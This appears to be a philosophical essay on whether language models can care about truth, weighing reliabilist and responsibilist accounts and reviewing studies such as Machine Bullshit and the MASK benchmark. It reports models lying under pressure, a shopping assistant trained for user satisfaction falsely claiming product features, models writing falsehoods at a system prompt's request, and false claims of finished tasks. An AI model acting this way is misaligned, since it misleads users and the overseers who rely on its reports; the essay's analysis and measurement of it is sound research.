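Suppose two models, one bold and one cautious, each take a test of 1,000 questions and answer 600 correctly. Of the remaining 400, the bold model answers 59 percent incorrectly and the cautious model 4 percent. Each abstains on the rest.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 16 |
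| Abstentions | 164 | 384 |
| Share of questions answered correctly | 60% | 60% |
| Share of answers that are true | 72% | 97% |

The two models would tie on an ordinary exam, which doesn't penalize errors. If each error loses one point, the bold model scores 364 and the cautious model 584. If each error loses nine points, the scores are −1,524 and 456.

Sosa treats the ability to recognize when one is not in a position to know as a distinct competence. The cautious model may therefore have a competence that the other lacks, though someone might attribute the difference to temperament alone because both have the same amount of knowledge. An archer who declines long shots will similarly miss less often without being a better shot.

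The argument depends on the assumption that the bold model knew the answers to all 600 questions it got right. But some of its guesses will have been correct, and the test counts a lucky guess as a correct answer. Suppose one guess in five is right. The bold model must then have guessed 295 times to produce 236 errors, and 59 of its 600 correct answers were luck. The cautious model would have guessed 20 times and been right four times. In Sosa's terms, about 541 of the bold model's answers were apt, compared with 596 of the cautious model's. The one-in-five figure is invented, but at any plausible rate the bold model would have known fewer of the answers than the cautious model, even though both got 600 right.

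Even if the two models knew the same things, they would not be equally good at telling the truth. The patient sees only the answer. If her question resembles those on the test, an answer from the bold model has a 28 percent chance of being false, compared with less than 3 percent for one from the cautious model. Deciding whether to speak is part of what a speaker does, so a definition that applies to statements has to count that decision. The restated definition does, since it requires a speaker's statements to be mostly true and seldom false.

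This makes abstention part of the competence only up to a point. A model that abstained on every question would have no competence for telling the truth, because it would never tell anyone anything. If the cautious model had chosen its 384 abstentions at random, it would have withheld true answers as readily as false ones. A model deserves credit for abstaining on the questions it would probably get wrong, and the cautious model must be quite good at this to be right 97 percent of the time when it answers.

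A model could instead answer everything and attach an accurate level of confidence to each answer. If the patient ignored the answers below 90 percent, she would do as well as if the model had abstained below that level. So a speaker can have the competence without staying silent, but it must somehow let its audience know which of its statements are good enough to act on. A bold model that states guesses and knowledge in the same assured tone does not do this.

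On this test, some language models do have a competence for telling the truth in some fields, and a few have it to a high degree. GPT-6.2 Astra has it for easy questions in text, but hardly for obscure facts it must recall without a search. Gemini 4 Argon comes much closer to having it for obscure facts, because it usually abstains when it lacks the answer. A reliabilist can give Argon credit for this whether it abstains out of concern for truth or because a scoring rule penalized guessing.

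## Can a language model care about the truth?

A responsibilist would want to know why Gemini 4 Argon abstains when it lacks an answer. Nora and Ellen, the two pharmacists, both look things up, but Nora does it because she fears a lawsuit and Ellen because she wants to get the answer right. If a language model could only have motives like Nora's, responsibilists would not count any of its good habits as virtues. If it could not have motives at all, it would lack even a self-interested one like hers.

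Writers on this question tend to hold one of four views. The first is that a model cannot have a truth motive. The second is that it has one, or has all we need, if it behaves in the right way. The third is that models are indifferent to truth because they have learned to aim at something else. The fourth is that the concern for truth belongs to the people who made the model. Some of these views are compatible, since a model might be indifferent now and come to care after different training.

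### Choice and awareness

*Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a direct case that the answer is no. It argues that an AI system can behave as a virtuous person would but cannot be virtuous, because it meets neither of two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle. An agent must have a choice about whether to act, and it must be aware of what it is doing. The article argues that an AI system has no choice because, once training has fixed a network's parameters, its calculations determine what it will say. Even the random choices that vary a chatbot's wording come from pseudorandom algorithms, which are also deterministic. The article also argues that the system has no more awareness than a spreadsheet, since it only performs calculations.

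The point about choice would also count against people if their actions have causes that settle them in advance. Many philosophers think that human actions do have such causes, and that people can be responsible for them anyway. If a customer asks Ellen about two drugs she knows well, there may be no chance that she will say anything but the truth, and we would not admire her more if there were. Her sensitivity to the evidence seems to be what matters, meaning that she would have answered differently if the evidence had been different. A network with fixed parameters can be sensitive to evidence in the same way.

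Control may also come in degrees. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* proposes a scale for how suitable an AI system is for judging virtue and vice. The scale is based on how people acquire virtue in stages, becoming more sensitive to what virtuous action involves and gaining more control over it. It is meant for judging virtue rather than having it, but a similar scale would suit motives. A four-year-old who keeps asking why the moon follows the car has some concern for the truth, though she has little control of any kind.

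Awareness is harder to deal with. The comparison with a spreadsheet is a weak argument, because a single brain cell presumably has no awareness either, and the question is whether a large number of simple operations can together produce it. But Zagzebski holds that motives are emotions. If emotions must be felt, a model that feels nothing has no motives in her sense, however well it inquires. There is no accepted test for whether a model feels anything.

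A responsibilist may not need a requirement this strong. Ellen can spend an hour absorbed in a database without feeling anything in particular about truth, and we would still say she did it because she wanted to get the answer right. That explanation seems to depend on what her concern makes her do, such as keep searching after she finds an answer that would have satisfied the customer.

### Accuracy for the sake of a reward

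Even if models have aims, truth may not be one of them. Marchal and colleagues write that AI agents are not explicitly truth-seeking at present. They do not independently question their own representations, look for evidence against them or revise core beliefs. When they pursue accuracy, they do so largely as a means to something else, such as satisfying a reward signal. For example, a model might search the web to confirm that a citation exists in order to earn a factuality reward.

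This makes the model sound like Nora, but the claim that a model is accurate "for reward" is ambiguous. It could mean that rewards during training produced the model's habit of checking, or that the model now checks to get a reward. The model is like Nora, who checks to stay out of court, only if the second is true.

Human motives come from training too. *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* quotes Aristotle's remark that moral virtue comes about as a result of habit, and adults form children's habits partly with praise and good marks. Suppose Ellen's love of accuracy began with gold stars at school. Nobody has given her one for decades, and she still looks things up, so she clearly isn't doing it for the stars. If a motive's origin in reward disqualified it, hardly anyone would have a good motive. *EudAImonia*, a paper on Christian virtue ethics and AI, proposes a recipe, informed by virtue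 ethics, for training language models by reinforcement learning.

Marchal and colleagues also seem to accept that reward can produce more than instrumental motives, since they suggest that developers could steer agents toward truth-seeking by giving them incentives for curiosity, verification and cross-referencing.

When the patient asks about her two drugs, usually no one is scoring the reply, and the model's parameters don't change. So the model can't be answering for the sake of a reward unless it has learned to aim at rewards, perhaps by working out what a grader would like to see. That could well happen. A pupil who gets marks for a neat laboratory notebook may come to love chemistry, or she may just learn to keep a neat notebook. Her teacher could find out which by looking at what she wrote on a day when the experiment failed and she expected nobody to check. Similarly, researchers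 could ask a model questions where a false but polished answer would fool the grader.

A better objection to the comparison is that a child already needs the truth before anyone trains her. If she is wrong about whether the stove is hot, she gets burned, whereas a model that makes the same mistake loses nothing. Perhaps nothing can matter to something that has nothing at stake. But having something at stake gives a person only the kind of reason that Nora has. Conscientious people also care about truths that make no difference to their lives, such as who wrote an obscure work of medieval mysticism. Having needs may explain how people come to care about truth without being part of what it means to care about it.

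What a model's training rewarded is better evidence of whether it cares about the truth than the fact that it was trained with rewards. A model rewarded for true answers could have learned to care about truth, though that is not the only possibility. It would be surprising if a model rewarded for pleasing people had learned to care about anything else.

### Behaving like someone who cares

Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, asks whether algorithms can have virtues, biases and beliefs if we define these by what they do, leaving aside what goes on inside the algorithm. On this approach, an algorithm is virtuous if it consistently behaves as a virtuous person would. It can consider several sources, as an open-minded person does, and developers can penalize it in training for being too certain or settling on a solution too quickly. It can be thorough by drawing on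 large and varied data.

Van Eyghen thinks that algorithms may surpass people in some virtues, including fairness. People who sincerely reject a stereotype often slip back into it when they are hurried or tired. Developers can remove some biases from an algorithm by cleaning its training data or changing the weight it gives certain variables, and the algorithm will not slip back. This is a good reason to expect fairer decisions, but nobody would say that a mortgage-approval program has come to care about fairness just because it has stopped using applicants' ethnicity.

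Van Eyghen is more hesitant about motives. If a motive for truth is a belief that truth is important and a desire to find it, computers do not have one. If it is only a reason to act in a certain way, algorithms do have one, because people program them to reach the truth or, more technically, to minimize some measure of error. That standard is too easy to meet, since a thermostat would have a motive for warmth. It also fits language models badly, because in pretraining a model minimizes its error in predicting text, and it can predict a mistaken post about drugs very accurately.

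Marchal and colleagues take a similar approach. They want AI agents to avoid false statements, recognize and admit the limits of their knowledge, pursue accuracy, and revise their beliefs instead of being dogmatic. They hold that agents that reliably do these things fulfill the same functions as virtuous humans "regardless of their internal states". This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that agents pursue accuracy for instrumental reasons, because an agent's reasons for pursuing accuracy should not matter if only its behavior does.

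The most charitable answer is that motives matter because they affect what an agent will do in new situations. Marchal and colleagues worry that when many AI agents interact, some might learn that deceiving others or withholding information is the best way to achieve their goals. An agent that is accurate only because accuracy helps it achieve its goals would stop being accurate when deception works better.

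Van Eyghen and Marchal and colleagues use responsibilist terms such as open-mindedness and humility. But Nora would pass their tests, because she behaves much as Ellen does and will keep doing so as long as people can sue pharmacists. It therefore seems more accurate to call both accounts reliabilism about behavior. The criterion in both is whether a speaker reliably does what a conscientious person would do, rather than whether it reliably reaches the truth, as in standard reliabilism.

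A stricter functional account could define a truth motive by everything the motive would lead a speaker to do, including in situations that have not come up. Suppose the database both pharmacists use turns out to have errors that no court would discover. Ellen would switch to a better one, and Nora would not bother. Their motives therefore have different causal roles, even if an observer could not have told them apart before the errors turned up. An account that attributed the truth motive to Ellen but not to Nora would be responsibilist in every respect except that it leaves out feelings.

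*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into terms that apply to language models. Its version of Zagzebski's definition explicitly requires a motive. Under this definition, a model knows a claim if and only if the claim is true, the model believes it, and the cause of that belief is "motivated only by truthfulness". A model believes a claim if its confidence in the claim is high compared with its confidence in the alternatives.

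The word "only" makes this requirement too demanding. Ellen surely knows a great deal about drugs, but she may not meet the requirement if she wants to keep her job as well as get the answer right. Mueller's requirement that truth be the primary motive is more reasonable.

Fierro and colleagues say it is an open question how to test whether a model meets the condition. They suggest that researchers might trace a prediction back to the training texts behind it, or look inside the network for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. They also mention work that sets aside a model's correct answer as a guess if the model would have given it without a crucial part of the question.

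These tests would be useful, but they distinguish good and bad sources of belief rather than good and bad motives. Nora recalls facts as well as Ellen does. Fierro and colleagues partly concede this when they say that their virtue-based definition may coincide with the justification-based one once we insist on concrete methods. Their definition is responsibilist, but their tests would measure something a reliabilist would also want to know.

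### Indifference to truth

A speaker with no concern for truth might still say whatever it has learned, as a drug leaflet does. It would be worse if it chose its words to serve some other aim. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of speech in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a student who bluffs his way through a seminar on a book he hasn't read doesn't keep track of it, and some of what he says may be true by accident. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter may not deceive us about the facts or about his beliefs, but necessarily attempts to deceive us about "his enterprise". The student pretends to be telling the class about the book, but he is trying to look as though he has read it.

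The Language Log post discusses a 2024 article by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who apply Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to ChatGPT. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. They are less sure that it produces the hard kind, which would require it to have intentions.

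One weakness of this argument is its inference from what a thing was designed for to what it is indifferent to. Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors have children, yet some people care deeply about questions unrelated to reproduction, such as who wrote a medieval text. Soft bullshit is also a rather thin notion, since it requires only a lack of concern for the truth. A thermometer has no such concern, but its readings are not bullshit, because only the temperature determines them. The charge is serious only if something other than the facts determines what the model says.

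*The Polite Liar* locates a language model's indifference to truth in its training rather than in a state of mind. It defines bullshit as a statement whose force depends on the impression it will make on the audience rather than on the evidence for it. Human raters tend to prefer complete, confident answers and mark down hedging, so training can push a model toward seeming reliable instead of toward truth.

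In the paper's example, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial chatbot for the current time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 p.m. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the time, it agreed and apologized. The model evidently had the information that it could not know the answer, but this did not affect what it said until the user brought it up, which the patient with the two drugs would not have known to do.

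The diagnosis of indifference to truth applies only where raters cannot tell or do not care whether an answer is true. *The Polite Liar* acknowledges that Anthropic's training method lists truthfulness among its principles, but argues that human raters still favor other things. Developers can also check some answers automatically, as in mathematics, and reward only the correct ones. So some models may be more indifferent than others, and the same model may be more indifferent about some subjects than about others.

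Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference. They compare what a model claims with what it believes. To estimate the belief, they put the matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and take the probability it gives to the first piece of each possible reply. Their Bullshit Index is then

index = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between how probable the model thinks a statement is and whether it asserts or denies the statement.

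Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a 90 percent chance of being true and the other half a 10 percent chance. If it asserts all the likely statements and denies all the unlikely ones, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts statements from both halves equally often, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. A consistent liar would deny the likely statements and assert the unlikely ones, so the correlation would be −1 and the index would again be 0. This fits Frankfurt's view that the liar still pays attention to the truth.

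Liang and colleagues used the index to study a simulated shopping assistant. In each scenario, a user wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a particular screen resolution. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows the percentage of cases in which one of these models, Llama-3-8b, said the product had the feature.

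| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Users liked the new assistant better, and more than 80 percent of its replies received the highest possible rating, but its index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. It also misled people more effectively with statements that were literally true but left out something important, and the harm these statements did to users' choices nearly doubled.

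This is good evidence that training can make a model more indifferent to truth. It is also evidence against the view that language models are indifferent by nature, because the same model's statements matched its information much more closely before the training. The models in the experiment were small, and developers do not always reward satisfaction alone. If one kind of reward can weaken the connection between what a model believes and what it says, another might strengthen it.

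The index still measures only part of what we would expect from a truth motive. A consistent liar gets a perfect score, and so does a model that sincerely reports its beliefs but never tries to find out whether they are true. In Williams's terms, the index partly measures Sincerity but barely measures Accuracy.

### A borrowed motive

Perhaps we should look for the concern for truth in the people who made the model. *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* denies that a machine can be virtuous but allows for "virtue-by-proxy". It adapts the idea from the computer scientist Nick Breems, who suggested that programs could inherit responsibility from their programmers. A conscientious programmer can write extensive error checks that keep working after she has left. The article says that when developers train a model on human feedback, the model displays by proxy the virtues of the people who gave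 the feedback.

Many useful things can't care about the truth themselves but were made by people who did. A drug leaflet's author, for example, may have cared a great deal about getting it right, and readers benefit from her care. Developers can also try to make a model that cares about the truth itself. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to value honesty as well as give accurate answers. Claude may or may not value honesty as Anthropic intends.

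The article argues that virtue-by-proxy is of limited use. Different raters want different things, their feedback usually just ranks one output above another, and some of what matters about virtue may be impossible to express as a quantity for a computer to maximize. A model can also pick up motives from its evaluators that nobody intended it to have. The shopping assistant, for example, learned to give its evaluators good news because good news pleased them.

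A leaflet also differs from a model in that its author thought about the very sentence the patient reads, while probably nobody at the company that made the model has ever thought about her two drugs. The developers may want the model's answers to be true in general, but they are not present to doubt this one.

Ellen's concern for truth affects how she responds when she hears a question and isn't sure of the answer. The developers' concern shaped the model months earlier, and it can affect today's answer only through something it left in the model, such as a tendency to search when unsure. If that tendency is rich enough, it counts as a truth motive on a strict functional account, and it is the model's own, just as Ellen's concern for accuracy is her own although her teachers gave it to her. If it isn't rich enough, the developers' concern helps explain why the model is reliable, but the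 model has only a competence. Saying that the model has a borrowed motive doesn't help in either case, though we may still want to hold the developers accountable for what the model says.

Van Eyghen thinks that algorithms will remain less intellectually autonomous than humans because other people set their goals, and might object that the motive would therefore not really be the model's own. But other people also set many of Ellen's goals when she was young. Her concern for accuracy is presumably her own now because she endorses it and would hold on to it if someone tried to talk her out of it. A model could at least hold on to its concern under the same pressure, and we can test whether it does.

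### What a truth motive would have to do

A strict functional account has to say what a truth motive does. A speaker that had one would at least

- look for more evidence when it was unsure, instead of settling for the first plausible answer,
- express only as much confidence as its evidence supported,
- correct its mistakes, including ones that nobody else had noticed, and
- accept some cost for the sake of accuracy, such as extra work, a lower score or a disappointed user.

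*The Polite Liar* gives a similar list for intellectual humility in a machine. A humble model would recognize the limits of its training, express uncertainty that matches its confidence, refuse to assert what it could not justify, and cite sources for claims that depend on them. These would all be improvements, but they mostly concern how a model should speak given the information it already has. A model could do well on them without ever trying to find anything out.

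Nora does most of what a truth motive requires, as long as mistakes are likely to get her into trouble. Ellen's willingness to give something up for accuracy distinguishes her from Nora, provided that she gets no other reward for it. One sacrifice would not prove much, since people also make sacrifices out of pride. But if a speaker gave up many different things, and the only thing they had in common was that accuracy required giving them up, it would be hard to explain this without saying that the speaker cared about the truth.

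The best evidence is about confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 questions that should be impossible or very difficult for models to answer. A quarter of them concern people, places and other things that do not exist. The rest ask about events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or a document from which the researchers have removed the answer. Each model receives an overall "epistemic honesty" score between 0 and 1, which combines how often it abstains or hedges (30 percent), how often it avoids stating a falsehood without qualification (45 percent), and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer (25 percent).

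The 14 models in the main analysis scored from 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet) for honesty. An inability to read the documents does not explain the low scores. When Şenol and colleagues put the missing answers back into the documents, the models answered 99.2 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right, although it ranked twelfth for honesty. In the matched cases where the answer was missing, the models abstained or hedged about 97 percent of the time. On these questions, then, they generally answered when the evidence was there and held back when it was missing, as a speaker with a truth motive would.

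The results for other questions are less encouraging. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back most often, on 86 percent of the questions, but its confidence matched its accuracy only moderately well. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best match but held back on just 28 percent. If a single concern for truth produced both behaviors, models that were good at one should tend to be good at the other. Şenol and colleagues found no reliable connection between these two parts of the score, although with so few models they could not rule one out.

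The exact scores also call for some caution, because a program classified the models' replies. When Şenol and colleagues compared its decisions on 560 replies with human judgments, its figure for how often models held back was about 14 percentage points too low, and the size of the error varied between model families. The same four models, all versions of Claude, still ranked in the top four under the human judgments.

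*The Polite Liar* also points out that a model's confidence can match its accuracy perfectly while it words every answer as a plain statement of fact, so the reader cannot tell which ones to doubt. The calibration part of Şenol and colleagues' score is open to this problem because it covers only answers that the model stated without qualification, and the researchers asked for the model's confidence separately, which the patient would not think to do.

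The test also gave models one turn to answer each question, with no tools or extended reasoning. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a model could not look for evidence or return to a mistake. Watching models do research is more useful for studying those parts of a truth motive.

Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that already do some of what is needed. These agents compare findings from several sources, evaluate their own reasoning as they work, and change their plans when they find a conflict. Marchal and colleagues also write that AI agents generally cannot correct their own errors without outside feedback, but the study they cite is from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since then.

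Even watching a model do research might not show whether it cares about the truth. Suppose a model tries one experiment on a new idea, stops, and writes a report that overstates the result. Stopping after one attempt would be worrying, since a researcher who wanted to know whether she was right would usually try something else as well. But the model might care about the truth and stop too early because, like Ellen, it can't tell good research from bad.

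The overstated report would be harder to explain in this way, especially if it were one of many. If the model were merely bad at judging its results, we might expect it to undersell them about as often as it oversold them. Errors that regularly favored the model would suggest that something besides the evidence was influencing its reports, perhaps a habit of writing what graders like to read. Human researchers oversell their work too, and we conclude that they care about truth but sometimes put other things ahead of it.

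So there is no good argument that a language model could never have a truth motive in the functional sense, and there is some evidence that current models have parts of one. But we lack good evidence that they would stay accurate when accuracy has a drawback. For the shopping assistant the drawback was small, since an honest answer would have disappointed the user, yet after its training it gave the false answer about two-thirds of the time. When Liang and colleagues told several larger models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims became about 26 percentage points more common in replies from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

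A more revealing test would let a model report its own mistake when no grader would otherwise find it and reporting it would lower the model's score. Ellen does something like this when she phones a customer to say that the advice she gave last week was wrong, whereas Nora would call only if she thought the customer might otherwise sue.

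## Does a motive make truth-telling more dependable?

Nora and Ellen give equally good advice as long as mistakes can lead to lawsuits, but the difference between them could matter if false advice became profitable. Suppose a drug company offers pharmacists a bonus for every box of its painkiller they sell. The painkiller is dangerous for some customers, but no court could trace the harm to a pharmacist's advice. Nora can now earn money by calling it safe without risking a lawsuit, while Ellen still wants to give the right answer. A responsibilist can use this case to argue that a truth motive matters even to a customer who cares only about getting true answers.

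1. We need speakers who tell the truth even when something rewards falsehood.
2. A track record supports conclusions only about conditions like those in which the speaker earned it.
3. A truth motive would carry truth-telling into new conditions.
4. So it is not enough for a speaker to be reliable if it has no truth motive.

The need for such speakers is fairly clear. People mostly reward falsehoods when they expect someone to act on them. Nobody would bribe Nora to misstate the boiling point of water, for example. The false answers they do reward are therefore also likely to do harm.

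But the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises imply that a truth motive would help without ruling out that something else would too. A thermometer has no motives, yet it shows the right temperature however much someone would pay for a different reading. So the argument also has to assume that nothing else would work as well as a truth motive in a speaker that people can tempt or pressure, such as a pharmacist or a language model.

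### Goods that hold across possible changes

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the most developed account of why we might want more from people than good treatment in actual circumstances. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that attachment, virtue and respect are all "robustly demanding", meaning that each requires a person to provide some benefit as things are and to be disposed to provide it if things were different in various ways. According to the New York Public Library's catalog description of the book, to give someone friendship I must be robustly attentive to their needs, and to give them honesty I must be robustly disposed to tell them the truth. On this view, if Nora tells a customer the truth but would have lied for a bonus, she has given the customer the truth but not honesty.

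Pettit developed the idea from his earlier work on freedom. A servant whose master happens to be kind may do as he likes, but he is not free, because the master could change his mind.

A claim that a speaker is robustly truthful has to specify a range of changes, because "robustly" can't mean "in every possible situation". If Ellen would lie to a gunman about where a customer lives, her customers have no reason to doubt her advice about drugs. They care whether she would stay truthful given changes such as a new bonus, a bad mood or an impatient manager. Much of the disagreement between reliabilists and responsibilists is about how we could know that a speaker is truthful across a range we have not tested.

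It is less clear that robustness is valuable in itself. Pettit is a consequentialist, as Paul Hurley explains in a review of the book, so he has to fit robust goods into a theory that judges actions by the value of their outcomes. *Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) argues that the resulting theory fails because it implies very implausible judgments about value. Zagzebski's espresso argument suggests a similar doubt. When a pharmacist gives a customer a true answer, the fact that the pharmacist would also have given it under other conditions seems to make the customer no better off today.

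The argument about truth-telling doesn't depend on Pettit's theory of value. A customer usually can't tell whether someone has offered her pharmacist a bonus, but she doesn't need to find out if the pharmacist would tell the truth either way.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the patient with the two drugs puts her question to an assistant on the website of the store that sold her the second one. The assistant is truthful 99 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, but only 60 percent of the time when a false answer would help the store make or keep a sale. Those occasions make up 5 percent of its use. Its average is then

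0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705,

or about 97 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a good average can hide a serious failure.

| Condition | Questions | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 95 |
| A false answer would help the store | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 295 |

About two-thirds of the false answers come from one-twentieth of the questions, including the patient's. An assistant that was truthful 97 percent of the time in both conditions would have almost the same average but give about 15 false answers to those 500 questions instead of 200.

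Testing the assistant on more questions would not reveal the problem unless the testers sorted the results by condition. If they took their questions from a pharmacy exam, they might never test the second condition, and would report that the assistant was 99 percent truthful. The average also depends on how people use the assistant. If the store expanded its range until half of all questions concerned something it sold, the average would fall to 79.5 percent without any change in the assistant.

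Companies sometimes judge a risk by how often they expect the bad condition to arise. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK, although the company's own framework had set a threshold of 50 percent. xAI argued that the result did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This is a reasonable point about the average risk, but it does not make the model any more honest with someone who does ask it for advice.

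### Lying under pressure

MASK is the best-known attempt to measure honesty on its own in the conditions where it is most likely to fail. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The pressure prompts are handwritten and come in six types. One type privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Others require it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to answer a question about a false statement it has already made.

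The researchers find out what the model believes by asking about the proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition and don't count anything it says as a lie. Another language model then identifies the answer each reply commits the model to, so that a program can compare them. On 150 sampled examples, the automatic procedure agreed with human labels 86.4 percent of the time.

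*The MASK Benchmark* reports results for about 30 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. The table gives percentages for four of them. Replies that were neither honest nor lies were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief.

| Model | Accurate beliefs | Honest under pressure | Lied | Lied at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 |
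| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 35.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of honesty, but it was explicitly honest in fewer than half of the cases. GPT-4o's beliefs were nearly as accurate as Claude's, but it lied much more often. This supports the premise about track records, since someone who had seen only their answers to neutral questions would not have predicted the difference.

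The finding about scale seems to point the same way, but it is only weak evidence that making a model larger makes it dishonest. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of a model's beliefs and −0.60 with its honesty. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, lied least partly because it seldom had a consistent belief to contradict. About half of its clear replies were lies. When the researchers left out the cases in which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened, and it disappeared when they gave each model ten chances to lie.

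Some of these replies may not have been lies. A pharmacist who writes a villain's speech for the local theater is not lying, and a model may treat a request for a misleading press release similarly. The researchers tried to exclude obviously fictional cases, and they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with their classification 83.6 percent of the time. This is some evidence of lying, because it shows that the model could usually recognize the falsehood, but it does not show that the model meant anyone to believe it. The researchers tried to write scenarios in which the falsehood would mislead someone, but they did not check for this intention case by case.

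Newer models generally do much better, though differences in scoring make their results hard to compare. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, lists scores from the 40s to just over 96 percent. The score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so evasive replies raise it. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one reader objected that evasion is not obviously honest or dishonest. Since evasive replies and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of the results, a model that scores 96 may have told the truth plainly in only about two-thirds of the cases.

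SpaceXAI, which now makes the Grok models, uses a version of the test that does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 1.9 percent for Grok 4.6 and 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5. The more lenient scoring must account for some of the improvement since Grok 2, but probably not all of it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying.

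Claude models have not become steadily more honest under pressure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes Anthropic's charts, Claude Mythos Preview was honest under pressure 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.3 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that this model is less honest under pressure than the Claude models released between it and Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the instructions a business gives the model before a user arrives) called for it. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but judged them "low-harm".

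In the same document, Anthropic describes a separate audit in which Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models. For example, it less often claimed to have finished tasks when it hadn't. Someone who had seen only the audit would have expected the model to do well on MASK too. The premise about track records therefore applies even to records that include temptation, because resisting one kind of temptation is only weak evidence of resisting another.

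### Candles and lines

The third premise, that a truth motive would keep truth-telling dependable in new conditions, is harder to support. Since 2012 the philosopher Mark Alfano has argued that trivial circumstances affect people's intellectual conduct too much for most people to have the virtues that responsibilists describe. His argument is known as the situationist challenge, after a similar argument about moral virtues such as compassion.

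In one experiment of this kind, people had to attach a candle to a wall using only matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. The psychologist Alice Isen and her colleagues found that people who had just watched a few minutes of comedy solved the puzzle more often than people who had watched a neutral film. If flexible thinking were a stable trait, it should not depend much on whether someone has just watched a comedy. Alfano concludes that responsibilists who define knowledge by intellectual virtue have to give up either their definition or the belief that most people know a great deal.

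Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s bear more directly on truth-telling. Asch asked people to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People who answered alone were wrong less than 1 percent of the time. When everyone else in the room, acting on Asch's instructions, gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it in more than a third of cases. Some said later that they had seen the right answer but did not want to stand out. Like the store's imaginary assistant, participants were truthful roughly 99 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and a little over 60 percent of the time under pressure, even though most of them presumably had some concern for the truth.

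Responsibilists have several replies. One is that virtue is rare, so we can't learn anything about the few who have it from experiments on ordinary people. About a quarter of Asch's participants never went along with the group, and perhaps they were the ones who cared enough about the truth. This reply is consistent, but it makes the third premise less useful. If only an unusually strong truth motive makes people robustly truthful, a customer needs to know how strong her pharmacist's motive is, not just that the pharmacist has one.

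Another reply is that a single test reveals little about a person. Someone's average conduct over many occasions may be quite stable even if a funny film affects what she does on one of them. That is true, but the problem with the store's assistant did not show up in averages.

The candle puzzle seems to measure ability rather than motive, since a person may want to solve it just as much before the comedy as after. Results can therefore change while the motive stays the same. This point applies less well to Asch's participants who saw the right answer, because the change was in what they were willing to say.

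A more modest response is to give up on broad traits. Mueller's account already allows a person to be conscientious about Camus and careless about Foucault. Ellen might be conscientious about drugs when talking to customers but not when her boss disagrees with her. There is good reason to think people have such narrow traits. But the narrower a trait is, the less we can infer from it about behavior in new conditions, which is what the third premise was supposed to let us do.

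Alfano has extended the challenge to reliabilists too, arguing that people's ordinary ways of drawing inferences are less reliable than reliabilists need them to be. If a competence depends on a person's mood, a reliabilist has to include that mood in the conditions under which the competence counts as reliable.

Wanting to know the truth is also different from wanting to tell it. Williams's hunter may carefully find out where the prey is and then keep it to himself, and a good spy may love the truth and still lie as part of the job. Montmarquet and Zagzebski mainly describe a motive to form true beliefs. The third premise is plausible only if the motive also covers what a speaker says and is strong enough to outweigh kindness, loyalty and greed.

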